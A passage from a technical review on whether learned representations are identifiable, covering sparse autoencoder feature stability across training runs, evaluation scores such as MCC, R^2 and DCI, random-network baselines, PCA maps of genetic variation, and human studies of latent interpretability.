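ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the data worst. Paulo and Belrose also found them more stable than TopK SAEs, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite, so the ranking seems to depend on how researchers train and compare the SAEs. Greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction, since JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features.

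With longer training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Removing the unstable features changed the language model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio that roughly compensates for the difference in how often the two kinds are active.

The individual unstable features rarely reappeared in different runs, but together they spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues identified the main directions among one SAE's unstable features, and these directions accounted for another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as that SAE's own main directions did. Different runs may therefore produce different sets of vectors within the same subspace.

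They reproduced this in a simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions and $k=8$. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. We would expect this from the spark condition, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so codes that use two or more of them are ambiguous.

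But the real subspaces are much larger than a plane. The unstable features' effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they occupy, was 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

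Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report a result that seems to conflict with this one. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary reappeared more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region should leave more freedom to rotate. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches were almost uncorrelated, so these weren't just accidental matches with a neighbour. The two results are compatible if the unstable features share a subspace without being close to one another, which is easy in several hundred dimensions.

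Lim and colleagues also found that stability drops sharply for large $k$. On Pythia-70M, whose layers have 512 dimensions, 64% of features were stable across three runs with $k=64$, 56% with $k=128$ and 3% with $k=256$. In 512 dimensions, the spark condition can hold only up to $k=256$. But four fifths of the latents were also inactive or nearly inactive at $k=256$, so non-unique codes are probably not the only reason for the drop.

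### Ordering the latents and penalising the weights

One proposed restriction adapts nested dropout, which makes the latents of a linear autoencoder principal components. Matryoshka SAEs already train the first few groups of latents to reconstruct the data without the rest, but leave the order within each group free. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, order every latent individually by minimising

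$$\sum_\ell p(\ell)\,\bigl\|X-D\Lambda_\ell\,\mathrm{TopK}(Z)\bigr\|_F^2,$$

where $Z$ contains the encoder's values before TopK, $\Lambda_\ell$ sets every latent after the $\ell$-th to zero, and $p(\ell)$ is the weight on keeping $\ell$ latents. They offer a theorem that if the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and its codes are non-negative, every global minimum recovers the true features in order of how often they occur.

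Nested dropout can't recover every dictionary of sparse features. Suppose two true features are 45 degrees apart, 60% of the data equal the first, and 40% equal the second. With $k=1$ and equal weight on keeping only the first latent and keeping both, the true dictionary has a loss of 0.20. A dictionary whose first vector lies halfway between the two features has a loss of 0.15, because that one vector reconstructs all the data fairly well. Nested dropout works for PCA because the best first direction is also part of the best pair, a property that sparse features generally lack.

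The method can still help in practice. In a simulation with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAE's average cosine with the true dictionary was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Agreement between runs rose less, from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma-2 2B, the ordered SAE's latents had a more consistent order than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but their average cosine between runs was lower, and only the earlier latents, roughly the first 1,000 to 2,000 of 4,096, agreed better. A consistent order is a modest benefit, because a researcher can match the latents of two runs afterwards.

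Penalising the weights seems to have a much larger effect. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small L2 penalty to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Since the decoder columns have a fixed length, the penalty effectively applies only to the encoder. By a strict measure similar to Paulo and Belrose's, the share of live latents common to three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%.

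However, the penalty killed about 90% of the latents. At $k=40$, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the result with an unpenalised SAE of that size. Their baseline SAE's features were also unusually unstable across runs. Fewer than 10% had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with a feature in another run, while Lim and colleagues found 64% stable in an SAE trained on the same layer of the same model, with half as many latents and $k=64$.

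### The same dictionary with different codes

Most of these studies compare dictionaries. But researchers who use an SAE usually want to know which features are active for a given input, and this can differ between runs even if the dictionary doesn't. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this by constructing a dictionary for which every encoder has an alternative with the same reconstructions and different active latents. With $k=2$, one such dictionary is

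$$(1,0),\quad(0,1),\quad\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1),\quad\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1,2).$$

One encoder can represent the point $(3,3)$ as 3 times the first vector plus 3 times the second. Another encoder with the same dictionary can represent it as $\sqrt5$ times the third plus $\sqrt5$ times the fourth, so the two codes share no active latents. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, so we need experiments to find out whether training produces them.

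To rule them out, Nelson and colleagues use a weaker form of the restricted isometry property. They take the latents that are active for either of two random inputs, and require the inequality only for vectors $v$ whose non-zero entries are among these latents. This ignores combinations that never occur in the data. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_s$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the corresponding $s$ dictionary vectors, they penalise

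$$\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^s(\lambda_i-1)^2,$$

which is zero when the vectors are orthogonal. For two vectors with cosine $c$, the eigenvalues are $1+c$ and $1-c$, so the penalty is $c^2$. In practice they apply it to the $2k$ latents with the largest values for a single input, since these are the most likely to be confused.

Their main theorem considers two SAEs that satisfy this condition and have a reconstruction error of at most $\epsilon$ on almost every input. If the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations and amounts, the two dictionaries and codes agree up to order and sign, with a discrepancy that vanishes as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. (When they later checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, they found that one of the assumptions about variety was too weak and replaced it.)

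They also made two changes to the network. The first keeps the $k$ entries that are largest in absolute value, so latents can be negative and the dictionary doesn't need separate vectors for opposite directions. The second uses an encoder that refines its code in five steps. The table shows the average cosine between matched dictionary vectors in different runs. It also shows the overlap of the codes, the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

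| | Simulation: dictionary | Simulation: codes | Pythia-160M: dictionary | Pythia-160M: codes | DINOv2: dictionary | DINOv2: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| with negative latents | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| and the isometry penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| and the five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

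In the simulation, the full method recovered nearly identical dictionaries and codes. The ordinary TopK SAE was at a disadvantage because the true codes contained negative values, which it would have needed twice as many latents to represent.

The results on real models are mixed. On Pythia-160M, the overlap was 0.40, so about 23 of the 40 active latents were the same in both runs. Allowing negative latents raised this to about 31, but adding the penalty lowered it to about 28. The penalty helped when Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with a standard algorithm that finds a sparse code for each input separately, and it helped the ordinary encoder on the vision model DINOv2. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both models but was less consistent than the original TopK SAE, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to the optimisation. The theorem is also hard to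 apply here, since the error on Pythia was still 0.15 for inputs of length one, far from the limit in which the discrepancy vanishes.

### Replacing the encoder

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that optimisation is a large part of the problem. They generated data from random dictionaries in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active features per observation. These dictionaries easily satisfy the spark condition because any 768 of their vectors are linearly independent. They trained SAEs with the correct number of latents on a million observations. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the learned features and the true dictionary when all features are equally common.

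| True features | TopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

With 12,288 features, the TopK SAEs essentially found nothing, since the correlation between their latents and the true codes was 0.02. (A cosine of 0.18 is therefore close to what unrelated dictionaries score after matching.)

Choi and colleagues' method removes the encoder. For each input, it searches for the best sparse code under the current dictionary using an L1 penalty, then re-estimates the active latents without the penalty, because the penalty shrinks them. It updates the dictionary from these codes and discourages very similar vectors from being active together. The method recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 simulated settings, including some in which a few features were far more common than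 the rest. The data therefore determined the features, but the ordinary SAEs failed to find them.

On four language and vision models, the average cosine between runs was 0.84 and the average correlation between matched latents was 0.78. Compared with the best competing method on each measure, the cosine was only 1.9% higher, but the correlation was 13.3% higher. The method requires more resources for training, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

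They also showed that duplicate features can inflate these scores. On the vision model CLIP, leaving out the term that discourages similar vectors raised the cosine from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 vectors were then duplicates.

Even the full method was less consistent on real models than in the simulations. Choi and colleagues suggest that real models may have more features than the dictionary can hold, or features that are distributed even more unevenly. Some concepts may also not be single directions. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and different runs could then divide the circle into different sets of directions that reconstruct it equally well.

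## What tests of identifiability can and cannot show

Most of the evidence so far comes from two kinds of test. Researchers either generate data from known variables and score how well a network recovers them, or train several networks and measure how similar their latents are. Both tests usually give a score between 0 and 1, but a high score doesn't always mean that the latents are identifiable.

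### Three scores for the same latents

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was the most common score, used in 25 papers, followed by the $R^2$ of a regression, used in nine, and DCI, used in two.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true variable with one latent, so it is suited to testing whether the latents match the true variables up to order, sign and scale. $R^2$ measures how well a regression predicts the true variables from all the latents together. If the regression is linear, $R^2$ is suited to testing the weaker claim that the latents are determined up to an affine map.

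DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Its disentanglement part also starts from a model that predicts the true variables, but measures whether each latent matters for only one of them. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of latent $i$'s importance that belongs to variable $j$, the latent's score is

$$D_i=1+\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{j=1}^d p_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

A latent's score is 1 if the latent matters for a single variable and 0 if it matters equally for all $d$ variables. The overall score is a weighted average of the latents' scores.

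The first section's example has latents $z_1=u_1+0.5u_2$ and $z_2=0.5u_1+u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are uncorrelated with variance one. Their MCC is 0.89, and their $R^2$ is 1 because linear regression recovers $u_1$ exactly as $(4z_1-2z_2)/3$, and $u_2$ similarly. If we measure importance by the absolute size of these coefficients, each latent's importance is split 2 to 1 between $u_1$ and $u_2$, which gives a DCI score of only 0.08. A paper could therefore report the same latents as nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on which score it uses.

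### Correlated variables

Now suppose that $u_1$ and $u_2$ have a correlation of $\rho$. The covariance of $u_1$ and $z_1$ is $1+0.5\rho$, and the variance of $z_1$ is $1.25+\rho$. By symmetry, the other pair has the same values, so

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1+0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25+\rho}}.$$

The table compares these latents with an equal mixture, like the one in the robot example.

| Correlation between $u_1$ and $u_2$ | MCC of $u_1+0.5u_2$ and $0.5u_1+u_2$ | MCC of $u_1+u_2$ and $u_1-u_2$ |
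|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.57 |

The formulas for the latents are the same in every row, but the scores change. At a correlation of 0.8, $u_2$ is already so similar to $u_1$ that adding half of it hardly matters. The equal mixture behaves differently because the difference $u_1-u_2$ becomes less and less related to either variable. (Joshi and colleagues state that MCC approaches 1 for linear mixtures as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. The last column is an exception.)

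Joshi and colleagues constructed their latents from the true variables by formula instead of training networks, so that poor training could not affect the scores. By default, they used 1,000 observations of five variables and averaged over five seeds. With correlated variables, MCC reached 0.97 even though the latents were still linear mixtures. DCI had the opposite problem, falling close to zero even for moderate mixing.

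They recommend $R^2$ when the true variables are correlated. This works for claims about linear maps, but $R^2$ can be misleading as a test of what a single latent represents. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, simulated three causally related hidden variables and trained a network to represent only the first. They then corrupted its latent by mixing in the other two.

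| | $R^2$ for $u_1$ | $R^2$ for $u_2$ | $R^2$ for $u_3$ | T-MEX errors, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-trained latent | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Corrupted latent | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

The well-trained latent predicts $u_2$ and $u_3$ only because they are related to $u_1$. The corrupted latent contains more of $u_2$ and $u_3$, but its $R^2$ for them is lower. The last column shows T-MEX, which Yao and colleagues propose as an alternative. It tests whether a latent still depends on a true variable once we know all the others, and counts the results that differ from the expected pattern. T-MEX identified the corrupted latent in all 50 simulated data sets, but it requires knowing every true variable and having enough data for the statistical tests.

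### Missing, surplus and random latents

The scores can also disagree when the number of latents differs from the number of true variables. Joshi and colleagues kept perfect copies of some of ten independent variables and dropped the rest. MCC stayed at 1 even with one variable left, because their version averages only over the matched pairs. Dividing by the number of true variables, as our earlier definition does, would reduce that score to 0.1. $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of variables kept. They prove that the DCI disentanglement score stays at 1 with unlimited data, since a missing variable has no importance for any latent, but they also describe the score as declining in their experiment.

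A representation can lack a separate latent for a variable without losing information about it. In the circuit example, voltage is current times resistance, so latents for current and resistance already determine it. None of the scores detected this kind of redundancy when it involved several variables.

When a network has more latents than variables, it can divide one variable among several latents. For example, $\sin u$ and $\cos u$ together determine an angle $u$, but neither does alone. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per variable to 0.65 with ten, even though the latents still determined every variable. For linear mixtures, DCI rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as latents per variable rose from 1.5 to 10. These results matter for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have many latents by design.

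More latents also mean more chances for accidental matches. If $m$ latents are pure noise and we compute their correlations with a true variable from $n$ observations, the largest is typically about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}.$$

This approximation is poor for small samples. It gives an MCC of 0.48 for noise with ten latents and 20 observations, but Joshi and colleagues report an actual MCC of about 0.83 for noise with half as many latents as observations. They advise against trusting MCC when the ratio of latents to observations, $m/n$, exceeds 0.1, but their formula doesn't depend on that ratio. For 4,096 latents and 400 observations, where the ratio is about 10, it gives only 0.20. Their other recommendation, to score random latents with the same $m$ and $n$, is safer. $R^2$ stayed near zero for noise because they computed it on held-out observations.

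### Chance agreement between networks

When the true variables are unknown, researchers compare networks with one another, and chance can raise these scores too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for two unrelated sets of $d$ and $d'$ uncorrelated latents with variance one, measured on $n$ inputs, the squared covariances between the sets add up to $dd'/(n-1)$ on average. Two unrelated networks with 500 latents each, compared on 1,000 inputs, therefore have squared canonical correlations that average about 0.5. Chance can make wider networks appear to agree more, and deeper ones too if we search all pairs of layers for the best match.

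Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its latent vectors no longer correspond to the other network's, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including any search over layers. They count only agreement above the level found in the shuffled comparisons. They applied this test to the hypothesis that large networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge on a common representation. The trend toward convergence mostly disappeared for measures of overall geometry. Their representations still matched in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

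This doesn't contradict the agreement that Nelson and colleagues found, because they compared repeated runs of the same kind of network. Shuffling also doesn't rule out agreement that comes from a shared bias, such as the preference for waves in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' denoisers.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

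To prevent this, the paper proposes comparing every finding with null models, which are networks that lack the mechanism in question. The simplest have the same architecture and random weights. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ null models and calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null models that score at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 null models, the smallest possible value is 0.0099.

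The paper tests this on probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a property of the text from a network's latents. In the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 randomly reinitialised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Probes probably work on random copies because the input tokens already contain much of this information and random layers preserve some of it. BERT may still represent sentiment, but the probes' accuracy is not good evidence that it learned to do so.

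In a third test, probes predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The null models kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything else. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Comparing the trained model with the null models separates what the later layers add from what was already in the embeddings.

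An accurate description of an SAE latent can also reflect the text rather than what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on normal and randomised Pythia models. They had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict where the latent is active. The predictions were often about as accurate for randomised models as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. They were near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding. The models did differ in the range of tokens that activated a typical latent, which was one or a few tokens at every layer of the randomised models but wider in the later layers of the trained models.

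*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. In one baseline, every decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. On Gemma-2 2B, this version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, and did about as well at editing facts in the model's output. But this limit still allows substantial learning. A vector can satisfy it and have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, while two random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fixed decoder vectors, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, and the explained variance was 0.58 instead of 0.85. The fixed version still matched the trained SAE at predicting a concept from a single latent, possibly because some of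 the 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

Beating a null model doesn't make an explanation unique. *The Dead Salmons* gives the example of a network that copies a binary input $X$ to two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is active. If we switch off $B$, the output still equals $X$, so $A$ alone seems to explain the network. By the same test, so does $B$. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. We need a different test, such as forcing $A$ to 1 when $X=0$. The output becomes 1, which the explanation that uses only $B$ can't predict. Only the explanation with both neurons passes all such tests.

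The paper describes this kind of non-identifiability as the deeper cause of unreliable explanations, and therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. It says researchers should specify which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure errors. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report them all. They can narrow the set by restricting the allowed explanations, much as a parameter restriction narrows the set of possible latents, or by intervening on the network in more ways. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

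### Matching the test to the claim

A sound test needs known variables or repeated runs, a score that ignores only the differences the claim leaves undetermined, a random baseline, and enough observations to distinguish the result from that baseline. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) matches its score to each claim, using MCC where it claims to recover individual latents and $R^2$ where it claims to recover only the subspace they span.

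| Claim | Data | Suitable score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method recovers individual variables when its assumptions hold | synthetic | MCC, with T-MEX if the variables are causally related | random latents |
| A method recovers the variables up to a linear map | synthetic | linear $R^2$ on held-out data | random latents |
| Runs agree up to a linear map | real, repeated runs | error of the best linear map on new inputs | shuffled inputs |
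| Training produced the representation of a concept | real, with labels | accuracy of a probe | randomised networks |
| The latents match the real causes | real, with known causes | MCC and T-MEX | random latents |

Synthetic data can also provide counterexamples. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 sparse features in 100 dimensions and gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs found 99.9% of them, while the other three kinds found almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK SAEs found 43% and the other kinds found 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, whatever the features of real language models are like.

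Tests on synthetic data can't show whether a method's assumptions hold outside the simulation. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested this with a tunnel containing a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The researchers control the true variables, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. One method had an MCC of 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real photographs taken with the same settings. They attribute the difference to noise from the light source and the camera, which the simulation left out. Two other methods mostly failed even on the simulated data, so their problems may lie in training. The photographs contained the necessary information, since a simple network trained with labels could recover all five variables.

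They point out that only failure is really informative, because a method that works in the tunnel could still fail on more complicated data. They also chose the distribution of the five variables to fit each method's assumptions. The experiment therefore tests assumptions about how causes produce images, but not whether causes in nature have the distributions that the theorems require.

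## Whether an identified representation is interpretable

Even if independent runs of a network agree on every latent, apart from order, sign and scale, someone still has to work out what the latents mean. Moran and Aragam distinguish whether a latent can be interpreted at all from whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. They argue that identifiability partly answers the first question and doesn't address the second. Their example is PCA, whose factors are well defined but often hard to interpret.

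No formal definition of "meaningful" exists, so no theorem can settle whether an identified representation is meaningful. Even an ordinary concept like size can mean physical size, file size or population size, depending on the application. A latent can also have a clear meaning that nobody cares about, such as the laboratory batch a sample came from.

### Waves in maps of human genes

In the late 1970s, the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues began using PCA to map human genetic variation. Each component assigned a value to every place on the map, and they interpreted the resulting gradients and waves as traces of particular ancient migrations. But PCA tends to produce such waves whenever nearby places resemble each other, whatever the reason.

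For example, take five villages along a coast. Between each village and the next, the frequency of every gene variant changes by an independent random amount with variance one. Nobody has migrated from anywhere in particular. If we subtract each variant's mean and run PCA on a large number of variants, the value of component $k$ in village $i$ is proportional to

$$\cos\frac{\pi k\,(i-\tfrac12)}{5}.$$

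| Component | Share of variance | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 | Village 4 | Village 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.81 | −0.31 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.81 |

The first component looks like a migration from one end of the coast to the other, and the second looks like people spreading outwards from the middle village. The components are unique up to sign because their variances all differ, and data on more genes would only confirm them, but neither migration happened.

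*Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes these periodic shapes as a known source of confusion and corrects for them by combining probabilistic PCA with a model of how genetic similarity falls with distance. The main gradient can also mislead when a migration did occur. In simulations of farmers spreading across Europe, it often ran at right angles to the spread.

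*A genealogical interpretation of principal components analysis* shows that we can calculate the components from the average time since each pair of genomes shared an ancestor. This gives the components a precise meaning, though a different one from that on the maps. Two population histories with the same average times produce the same components, so choosing between the histories requires other evidence.

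### Loadings and labels

One way to interpret a latent is through its loadings, the weights that connect it to the measurements. Moran and Aragam suggest that if the genes that load on a factor share a biological function, the factor can be interpreted as that function. Similarly, the sparse VAE's latent for science-fiction films was easy to name. This doesn't work for pixels, for the same reason that a fixed mask doesn't. Interpreting loadings also requires identifiability, because rotating the latents changes the loadings, as in the earlier factor-analysis example.

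To connect latents to meaningful concepts, Moran and Aragam recommend using additional information, such as concept labels or records of which experiment produced each observation. Some methods they review require the latents to predict a label, and others learn which latent each intervention changes.

Labels can also partly make up for a lack of identifiability. If the representations from two training runs agree only up to an invertible linear map, a concept that a linear classifier can extract from one can also be extracted from the other, so labels for that concept can locate it in both. The rest of the representation remains as ambiguous as before.

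### What people could do with the latents

Whether people understand a set of latents is an empirical question, and few researchers have tested it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people one slider per latent and asked them to turn one image or curve into another. The researchers expected people who understood the sliders to succeed more often. The images came from dSprites, and each curve was the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. For each data set, 15 online participants tried an autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose latents were the true variables. Participants could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds.

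| Data | Latents | DCI disentanglement | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | true variables | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | true variables | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

People did better with less entangled latents, but even with the true variables they failed to match about a fifth of the targets. One participant commented that two of the VAE's sliders each moved the shape diagonally, much as the robot's rotated latents moved the cup and the knife together. The participant could describe these partially mixed latents but found them confusing to use.

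A second task asked participants to judge whether a single latent was low, medium or high, using example images. The true variables had no clear advantage. In one version, participants were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder's latents on the curves and 65% for the true variables. They mostly matched pictures by eye without working out what the latent did. Some true variables are also angles, which make this task unfairly hard because their lowest and highest values look the same. Automated scores for SAE latents also usually test one latent at a time, so they may have a similar weakness.

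Ross and colleagues then used MNIST, where the true variables are unknown. Participants matched 38% of the targets with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE and 62% with a VAE variant that penalises dependence between latents. Adding a latent trained on digit labels to that variant raised the figure to 73%. In a smaller study, participants gave the variant's latents names like "3-5-6", because moving a slider turned one digit into another. Adding the digit labels made the other latents easier to name, and participants gave them names like "rotation" and "thickness".

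Part of the improvement probably comes from choosing the digit directly, which already brings the image close to the target. But the MNIST results leave out anyone who matched no targets. With ten latents, this and other exclusions removed 58% of the people who tried the autoencoder but only 12% of those who tried the labelled model, so the real gap was probably wider. Going from five latents to ten hardly changed the labelled model's success rate, but in the smaller study the average rating for understanding fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5, so people can apparently complete the task with latents they don't understand well.

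These experiments compare mixed latents with unmixed ones, which is not quite a test of identifiability. A better test is to compare PCA, which has unique directions when the variances differ, with NMF, which often doesn't. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) applied both methods and a clustering method to the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. Participants saw a highlighted part of an image, chose which of five components it belonged to, and described each component in one or two words. NMF's components were the most interpretable, although PCA's reproduced the classifier's predictions best. So the less uniquely determined representation was easier to understand. The display may have helped NMF, because it highlighted only regions with high scores and so left out the negative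 end of each principal component.

Researchers have also asked people about SAE latents, but only about a few. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), 32 participants chose the best name for each of 15 latents and preferred the names from the paper's own method to those from an older one. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used two latents, and participants took 25 minutes on average to go through both. At that rate, one person would need more than three million hours to go through Gao and colleagues' 16 million latents.

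Language models therefore do most of this work. In *C²R* (2026), three people and a language model used descriptions of 30 latents to predict when each would be active. Their predictions agreed 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. This supports replacing people with the model for this task, but doesn't show that the task measures understanding.

### Many explanations of one network

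More than one explanation can fit a network even when its latents are unambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that fit each of several small trained networks with known weights. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

The following network, which is even smaller than theirs, also computes XOR. Its inputs are $a$ and $b$, its first layer contains $h_1=2a+b$ and $h_2=a+2b$, and its second layer contains

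$$g_1=\tfrac13(h_1+h_2),\qquad g_2=\max\bigl(0,\tfrac13(h_1+h_2)-1\bigr).$$

The output is $g_1-2g_2$.

| $a$, $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We can describe the network as a logic circuit by choosing a threshold for each neuron and counting the neuron as "on" when its value reaches that threshold. With thresholds of 2 for $h_1$ and $h_2$, the first layer copies the inputs, and the second layer computes "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$". If we instead set the thresholds at 1 for $h_1$ and 3 for $h_2$, the first layer computes "or" and "and", and the second layer copies the results. Both descriptions correctly predict whether each neuron is on from the layer before it.

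An intervention can help us choose between the two descriptions. If we run the network on $(0,1)$ but give $h_1$ the value it has on $(1,1)$, the first description predicts an output of 0 and the second an output of 1. The actual output is $\tfrac13$, which is closer to the first prediction.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Without interventions, they found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR on their own, with an average of 536 logical interpretations each. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as an algorithm's steps would. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network, including some for each of the two.

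Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had just one logical interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 valid subnetworks were found in the last few layers alone.

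Two subnetworks count separately even if they differ by one unnecessary connection, so these totals exaggerate the number of really different accounts. The networks, or the parts the researchers could search, were also tiny. But two clearly different algorithms passed the strictest test on the same network, whose weights and latents were known exactly. So knowing the latents exactly does not determine how to describe them.

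To reduce such ambiguity, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes restricting the allowed explanations when several models predict the same observations (underspecification), and using more targeted interventions when several mechanisms inside the network are each enough to produce the behaviour (overdetermination). Parameter restrictions mainly address underspecification, though a smaller network may also have fewer redundant mechanisms.

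### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique. It may be good enough if it correctly predicts what a network will do, or lets us change its behaviour. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this pragmatic approach and the search for complete understanding as separate research directions, and lists the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

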